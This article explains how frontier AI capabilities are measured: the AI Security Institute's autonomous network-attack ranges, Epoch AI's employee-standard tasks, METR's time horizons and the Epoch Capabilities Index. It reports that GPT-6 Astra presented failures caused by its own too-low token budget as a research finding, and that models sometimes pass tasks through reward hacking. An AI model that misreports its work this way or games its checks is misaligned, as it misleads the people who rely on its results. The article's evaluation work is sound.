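A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish. The AI Security Institute first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges but found them too simple and unrealistic (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*), so it built its own ranges.

The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens and averaging 22 steps. A newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

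The average number of steps completed tracks gradual change better than the number of completed attacks. If every step had to work the first time, a model with a 95% chance of success on each step would complete all 32 only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. Real models can retry, but a small gain in reliability can still look like a sudden new ability when only completed attacks are counted.

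The range has also helped measure the gap between developers. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), did about as well on the range as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Such a comparison gives a lag in months and uses only the models' ranking, so the steps need not be equally hard.

The AI Security Institute then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into it in every completed run.

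| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Best result as of July 2026 | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | 12 of 12 runs |

In about eight months, the frontier went from first completing a small, weakly defended network to completing a hardened one every time. GPT-5.6 Sol led on the earlier range but scored zero on Zero Energy, which shows that the new range is harder but not by how much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute could not quantify the difference and noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more tokens or different prompts.

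The set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. The next version of Zero Energy will test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately. Because that makes it a new test, the two Astra models will have to take it as well.

### A fixed employee standard

Epoch AI has tried fixing the pass mark instead of the difficulty. It gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described a round with six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a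 model.

The models may have met the easier requirements first, so the 65% does not mean that they were 65% of the way to completing the tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. An employer would have rejected that report even if the rest of it was good.

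Epoch repeated the exercise in November with a group of six that included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the six met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A standard of this kind has a meaning that most benchmark scores lack, and nobody needs to raise it when models improve. But Hong and colleagues have already removed a simple chart-making task from the suite because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a suite of 11 tasks averages 65%, adding back one task with a perfect score raises the average to about 68%. Removing each task as soon as a model masters it would hide progress that the standard could otherwise show. The standard may also drift, because Epoch's staff now use AI in their work and their employer may come to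 expect more of them.

### When a model passes everything

A suite can only put a lower bound on the capability of a model that solves every task in it. On the logistic curve from the first section, the probability of a perfect score keeps rising with capability, so the best-fitting estimate of the model's capability is infinite. METR needs longer tasks for the same reason.

Repeating the same tasks does not show whether a model could complete harder ones. Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on Zero Energy at least 78% of the time, but they don't show how much harder a network it could break into. The AI Security Institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling".

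A lower bound is enough for a cumulative-change alarm as long as the alarm level lies within the suite's range. For example, an alarm set to go off when a model first completes Zero Energy would have worked. But a developer who wants to show that a model is not dangerous needs an upper bound, which requires the model to fail at a relevant task despite good elicitation.

One partial substitute is to measure cost and speed once success rates no longer differ. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). This separates two models with perfect records, although the cost also depends on OpenAI's prices.

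The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches to showing that a model's risk is low. The first compares a new model with an older one that its developer has already judged safe. This works well for weaker models but provides little evidence about one that outperforms all its predecessors. The second looks for a skill that an attacker would need and the model lacks, such as the ability to guide a beginner through laboratory work. The conclusion fails if experts have picked the wrong skill. The third simulates a large part of an attack with human volunteers and compares the success rates of those who have the model's help and those who don't. Such trials measure the risk most directly, but they are slow and expensive.

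When models saturate their tests, companies have also relied on human judgment. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's tests of whether it could automate AI research, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said it could not, but outsiders have little way to check an answer like this.

In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for an upcoming Astra model before it had finished measuring the model's hacking ability. Early tests could not rule out "Critical" ability, the highest level in the company's safety framework, so OpenAI strengthened the safeguards to suit a model at that level.

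## Human working time as the unit

Hours of skilled work, unlike percentage scores, have no upper limit. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, therefore rates a model by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure as the task-completion time horizon. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

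### From timed experts to a curve

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. This gives one very slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people need one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 8, or two hours, while the ordinary average is 3.3 hours.

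About four people attempt a typical task. If too few succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long the task takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks, 29% of which had times estimated this way.

The model then attempts every task, usually six times, with a limit on tokens and time. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. People at METR check suspicious passes, because models sometimes get a pass from the program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

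Finally, METR fits a logistic curve like the one in the first section, using the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty. If t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and each doubling of the task length t lowers the log odds by β. At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are four to one and their logarithm is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

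Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths.

| Task length | log₂ of hours | Successes out of 10 | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 9 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 8 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 5 | 49% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 2 | 22% |

The best-fitting curve has an α of about 1.22 and a β of about 0.63. This gives a 50% horizon of 3.8 hours and an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. If the model had solved three of the 16-hour tasks instead of two, its 50% horizon would have been 4.8 hours, so one extra success in 40 attempts raises the result by about a quarter. METR's real fit uses far more attempts and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so that a set of crossword puzzles does not count as many independent pieces of evidence.

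The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons depends only on the slope, β. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of about one-fifth, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. At that slope, a 99% horizon would be about 1/200 as long as the 50% horizon, or 71 seconds for a model with a four-hour 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

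### What the number does not mean

METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not two hours of the model's running time. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. METR wants tasks that people cannot split up so easily, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

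A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks that take people about the same time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

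This spread makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the figures, distinguishes the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty from the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a random task. Suppose the tasks of some length divide equally into typical, easier and harder ones, which a model solves 80%, 98% and 30% of the time. Its chance of solving a random task of that length is then only 69%. METR's method comes closer to the typical-task definition, which gives longer 80% horizons.

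METR's task times also reflect how long a newcomer would take, because its experts see each task for the first time, as a freelancer or a new employee would. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that METR counts as two hours might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes.

### The first series

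In its March 2025 paper, METR tested 13 models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password. METR included these so that models as weak as GPT-2 could score on some tasks. Another 97 tasks ranged from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven were research engineering problems of about eight hours each. METR drew on more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

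Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Kwa and colleagues noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. If the trend since 2019 continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" scored its longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves.

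### How version 1.1 moved the old models

By the end of 2025, the best models were solving most of METR's suite. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on six of the earlier 14 but on only five of the 31, and it relied on estimates for the other 26.

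METR ran 14 models again and published both sets of estimates. These seven show the pattern:

| Model | 50% horizon, version 1.0 | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
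| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but those for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so measured growth became steeper. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old version and 91-fold on the new one, although the models had not changed. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the annual growth rate from 4.6 times to 6.9 times. METR attributes the shift to the new tasks coming from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

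The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than a full re-measurement would give, because METR could not easily run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new set-up and carried over their old estimates. If the new set-up would have lowered these models' horizons, as it did GPT-4's, the combined series understates the growth.

METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, the change lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, METR ran three models on both systems and got nearly the same results from each system, so it attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to chance.

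### Running out of long tasks

METR revised the series again on 3 March 2026 to correct a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The strength of the penalty affects the horizon because a flatter curve crosses the 50% line in a different place. In the invented example above, flattening the slope from 0.63 to 0.5 would lengthen the horizon from 3.8 hours to 4.1. The effect is largest when a model solves nearly every task, because few failures remain to determine where its curve falls.

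Claude Opus 4.6 was already in that position. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Two days after the correction, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but called the January forecast much too conservative.

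Claude Mythos Preview followed in May, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or almost a year of progress at the version 1.1 pace. Only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Even below that limit, a few tasks can strongly affect the result. METR (2026) found in a March note that reasonable alternatives to its statistical choices mostly gave results within the published margins. The choice of tasks mattered more. About 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the subjects that happened to be common at a given length could shift the result. *How to game the METR plot* argues more harshly that 14 tasks drove the discussion of AI progress in 2025. Since METR publishes the topic of each task, a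 developer could also train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR does keep the content of most tasks private, and it tests open-weight models only through providers that agree not to retain the questions.

### The update of 20 November 2026

METR responded to the shortage with a new suite, TH2, whose tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, together with a modelled capability index called MCI. They also say in the second half of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

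Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. If the trend continued, models would reach a working month after about two more doublings, in 2027, at least a year before the earliest date in the 2025 extrapolation.

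Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months is faster than before depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. The original paper gave seven months, although press accounts of the update said the original chart had shown four. Version 1.1 gave 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so 3.6 months is faster than the first estimate and slower than the second. A later section describes the tests needed to separate a real acceleration from these differences.

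Most of the long tasks in the new suite have no measured human completion time. Their lengths are mainly estimates, so "a week's worth of work" is a less certain figure than the minutes and hours in the 2025 paper.

The update also includes tasks that need judgment and that no program can score. In one, a model had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the proposals and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 still reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

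METR therefore reports results on the long tasks in hours and results on the judgment tasks as grades relative to a standard, with no shared unit. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is substantial, but nobody can convert it into doublings.

### Is every doubling the same size?

In METR's curve, each doubling of task length counts as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 models' results on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and in their fuller version they also let each task be easier or harder than its length suggests. Their curves predicted results left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's formula did.

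They found that difficulty for AI rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In that two-to-30-minute range, a small change in ability or in the choice of tasks changes the horizon a lot. This may partly explain why the estimates for GPT-4 shifted so much in version 1.1.

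No task in that suite was longer than 30 hours, so the analysis can't show whether a similar bend occurs at greater lengths. There is reason to suspect one, because long jobs outside a test involve other people, background knowledge and goals that change or that nobody can score automatically. METR concedes that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Its follow-up research found that AI agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks. Scores on the messier tasks of 2025 were lower but rose about as fast. If that still holds, the horizon overstates what models can do in ordinary work by some factor, but the growth rate is still about right. This evidence is limited, though, because a program could still mark those messier tasks.

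People also become less reliable as tasks get longer. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, 286 succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% or 80% target is therefore too strict for long tasks, and that testers should compare a model's success rate with the human rate at each length. On that basis, it predicts that models will match people at every length in about 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR has played down its human success rates because participants had little incentive to persevere with long tasks, so a failure may mean that someone gave up on a task an expert could complete.

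### The cost of a human week

Timing people becomes more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks get longer. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take up to 160 hours of skilled labour, so 30 such tasks would take up to 4,800 hours, nearly twice the human time behind the entire 2025 paper. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the labour needed to time each new task would also grow tenfold in a year. Estimating the times would reduce this labour, but it would weaken the link to a measured quantity, which is what made hours attractive as a unit.

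In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much errors in the human times could affect METR's results. Allowing for uncertainty in each task's time widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

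An error that multiplies all the times by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without tilting it, but an error that grows with task length tilts it. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour, but experts overestimate the longest ones, and a supposed 40-hour task takes only 20. The rise from one hour to 40 is 5.3 doublings, while the rise from one to 20 is 4.3, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.4 months. ErnestScribbler identifies one such bias that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and progress has been faster than the chart shows.

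### When the experts use AI

How much an expert can do in an hour depends on their tools, and many experts now work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

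If METR let its experts use the current AI assistant while it timed them, this eight-hour task would have become a 4.4-hour task within months. The measured horizon of a model that could just complete the task would fall by almost half, even though the model had not changed. Measured horizons could even stay flat as models improved, because each improvement would also shorten the human times used to measure them.

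The human reference therefore needs a date and a fixed set of tools, such as a professional in 2024 working without AI. METR can keep using the times it has already recorded, but comparable new ones are harder to add. People who have relied on AI for two years may work more slowly without it, and anyone estimating a task's length has to imagine a way of working that is going out of use. The pilot suggests a way to keep the human side constant, which is to have people work on the same task in the same month with different models. This compares the models directly, so METR doesn't need to estimate how long the task would take without AI.

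### Other fields and ordinary work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, the group found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Anyone citing a figure such as "one working week" therefore needs to name the field it applies to.

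Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on the work OpenAI and Google employees give to AI. In the company data, the horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam took those estimates from a conversion of Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not from METR measurements.

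Some of this gap could come from whose working time is measured. If the companies' task lengths reflect people who already know the code, METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as they do would explain much of the gap, leaving a factor of roughly two to eight. The messiness of real assignments could account for some or all of the rest. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

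But a constant difference between newcomers and insiders cannot explain why the gap is growing. Naam calculates that it has roughly tripled since June, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend, if extended, would predict. A few months of data from one company are not enough to settle the matter. If the difference in growth rates lasts, though, it will undermine METR's main defence of the unit, which is that the growth rate is reliable even where the number of hours is not.

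## Linking many benchmarks on one scale

METR's measurements in hours require very long tasks and people to time on them, and both are becoming scarce. Another way to build a long record, without new tasks, is to combine the scores that models already have on many different benchmarks. Epoch AI set out a method for this in December 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Two of the paper's five authors work at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Epoch AI applies the method to a growing collection of scores in its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

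The method adapts item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve from the first section. Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer program starts with guesses for all of them and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. For the paper, it had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible pairings. It used no information about release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise over time.

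### Joining an old test to a new one

Three models and two tests are enough to show how the joining works. The figures are invented.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.2 and the old test's difficulty is 110. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score. The old model's 27% puts it five points below the old test's difficulty, at 105, and the middle model's 88% puts it ten points above, at 120. The middle model's 12% on the new test puts it ten points below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 130. The new model is five points above that, at 135, so it is 30 points ahead of the old model, although the two never took the same test.

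The upper half of this scale depends on one score, the middle model's on the new test. If bad luck or a poor prompt had lowered that score to 8%, the new test would move to 132 and the new model to 137.

The slope is a bigger problem because the three models' scores fit a slope of 0.1 on the new test just as well as 0.2. With a slope of 0.1, the middle model's 12% would put the new test at 140 and the new model at 150. A second model with scores on both tests would show which slope is right. If its old test score put it at 125, it should score 27% on the new test with a slope of 0.2, but 18% with a slope of 0.1.

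With real data, the program fits all the overlaps at once, so an error in one score matters less. But it can't make up for missing overlaps.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes doesn't change the predicted scores either. The scores therefore can't determine where zero lies or how large a point is, and someone has to choose both.

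In the paper, Epoch AI gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, the group rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Ratios on this scale are meaningless, as they are for degrees Celsius, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

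Differences between models on this scale are meaningful, but what they mean depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35 more. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of success by about 19 on the first test and by about three on the second.

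According to Epoch AI, a ten-point gain on its index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumption about spacing comes from giving every benchmark the same S-curve, with only the position and width varying. Researchers can use the scores to check whether a particular test fits the curve, but not whether equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability.

The two anchors have no margin of error because their values are set by definition. Other models' margins of error describe uncertainty in their position relative to the anchors. The gap between the anchors also sets the size of a point, so a change in the estimate of that gap changes the other models' scores. If new data shrank GPT-5's estimated lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5%, a model at 174 would rise to about 176 even if its own benchmark results stayed the same.

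One anchor has already changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned a score of 150 to GPT-5 at its "medium" setting, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers. The index now combines each model's results at all settings and assigns 150 to GPT-5 at its best. Suppose the better settings add two points to GPT-5's score on the original scale. The gap between the anchors would then be 22 original points instead of 20, and a model at 174 on the original scale would be at 170 on the new one.

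### The scores behind the index

The index covered nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch in 2025 and 41 in June 2026. By September, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59, with results for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond. It takes scores for 32 more from other groups' leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14, most of them old tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande. The index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few scores, so it can't show progress from GPT-2 or GPT-3.

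Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark's scores so that guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score as one. The correction can be large. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems below the hardest tier had errors, so a model could legitimately score at most 57% on them, and rescaling turns a raw 40% into 70%.

Two changes of method have affected the results. The paper's program found the single best-fitting value of each number, whereas the current program uses Bayesian statistics to find the range of values that would plausibly produce the observed scores. Epoch AI publishes the average for each AI model and an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The current program also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

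Epoch AI's other change is to take each model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings. This suits a measure of what models can do at their best, but it favours models that testers have run many times. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of five will average 2.3 points above a typical run.

These values come from Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, as it stood in September 2026:

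| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous high, which is about four months of progress at that rate.

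### How far the index is "saturation-proof"

When it launched the index, Epoch AI called it "saturation-proof" because it allows comparisons to continue after individual benchmarks saturate. The index does allow this. It has no maximum value, and it has kept rising since MMLU saturated because it also includes harder tests.

The index still needs some tests that the best models find hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates how precisely a single score can estimate a model's ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would put a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. The second margin is probably too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for scores being less noisy near the ceiling than in the middle. Even so, estimates are less precise near the ceiling, which affects the newest models most.

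The published intervals follow this pattern, widening from 2.8 points for o1 to 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5, partly because Claude Fable 5 is farther from the anchors. At the trend rate, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress. Anthropic, which runs its own version of the index, had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Most of the benchmarks in its collection were too easy for the model, so few could help place it on the scale.

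Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on all but three hard tests would be left out, however many tests it had taken. The rule is sensible because the formula would otherwise have to place such a model almost at random, but it means the index could lack values for the most capable models, which are the ones readers most want to compare.

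New hard tests prevent this, but they introduce a different error at first. When few models can do much on a test, most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the Rosetta Stone paper warns that the program then tends to overestimate the test's difficulty. The first model to do well on such a test may be rated too highly, and its rating may fall once other models catch up.

Linking benchmarks also requires enough models with scores on both the old and new tests each time the tests change. Models from 2023 and 2026 rarely have informative scores on the same test, so the link between those years depends on models released in between. Testers can strengthen that link only by running those models on more of the old and new tests.

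Replacing outgrown tests is now part of maintaining the index. Its list of benchmarks grew by 18 entries between June and September 2026, and people had to write those tests, run models on them and decide that they belonged in the index.

### Data vintages

Each time Epoch AI adds scores, its program recalculates all the values, so a model's value can change even when nobody has retested it. Economists face the same problem with figures such as national income, which statistical offices revise for years after publication. Economists use the word "vintage" for the set of figures available on a given date.

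An earlier table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, but by September 2026 its score had been revised to 153.1. The revision is small, but an alarm set at 153.5 would have gone off at the first score and not at the second. Scores change more when the method changes. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at 142.0 on its medium setting, while the September table uses the best score across settings and lists it at 145.9. Anyone who treated the two scores as the same measurement would see nearly three and a half months of progress in a model that had not changed.

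Mixing vintages also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an old model has 140 points and a new one has 160 in the March vintage, and they have 138 and 161 in the September vintage. The gap is 20 points in March and 23 in September. A reader who subtracts the old model's March value from the new model's September value gets 21, which matches neither vintage.

Epoch AI could prevent most such mistakes by keeping a public archive of vintages. Each entry would need the date, all the benchmark scores, the program version, and the resulting value for every model and benchmark. The program is already public, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so outsiders could then reproduce any past figure. When the method changes, Epoch AI could run the old and new programs on the same scores and publish both results, much as NAEP gave its old and new tests in the same year. This would separate revisions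 caused by new evidence from those caused by a new formula.

To check its own index, Anthropic refitted the model for each past release date, using only the data available at that time. An alarm would need the same restriction, because it has to act on the figures that exist on the day. Its rules should also state whether a later revision to the figures can cancel it.

### METR's horizons as an input

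Comparing the ECI with METR's time horizons was a good check when the index was new, because METR's results were not yet part of it. For the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI used about 60% of the models METR had tested to find a formula that converts capability into the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the formula on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm, more than most single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond accounted for 75%, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

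When the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) launched, about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If the ECI rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's version 1.1 estimate for models since 2023.

METR's time horizons have since become one of the 59 inputs to Epoch AI's index. They have limited influence on most models' index scores, but can matter more for a new frontier model with few informative benchmark results. If both measures now show a jump for the same model, they are not fully independent evidence of it. Epoch AI could restore the time horizons as a separate check by also publishing a version of the index without METR's data.

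### Several abilities in one number

Two models with the same ECI can be good at different things, so the index can't tell a programmer which of them to use.

The Rosetta Stone paper measured how much this matters by comparing the scores its formula predicts with the real ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The remaining errors were partly systematic. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

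Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had found a similar pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which models differ most, then the next such combination unrelated to the first. Two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because models with high values were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

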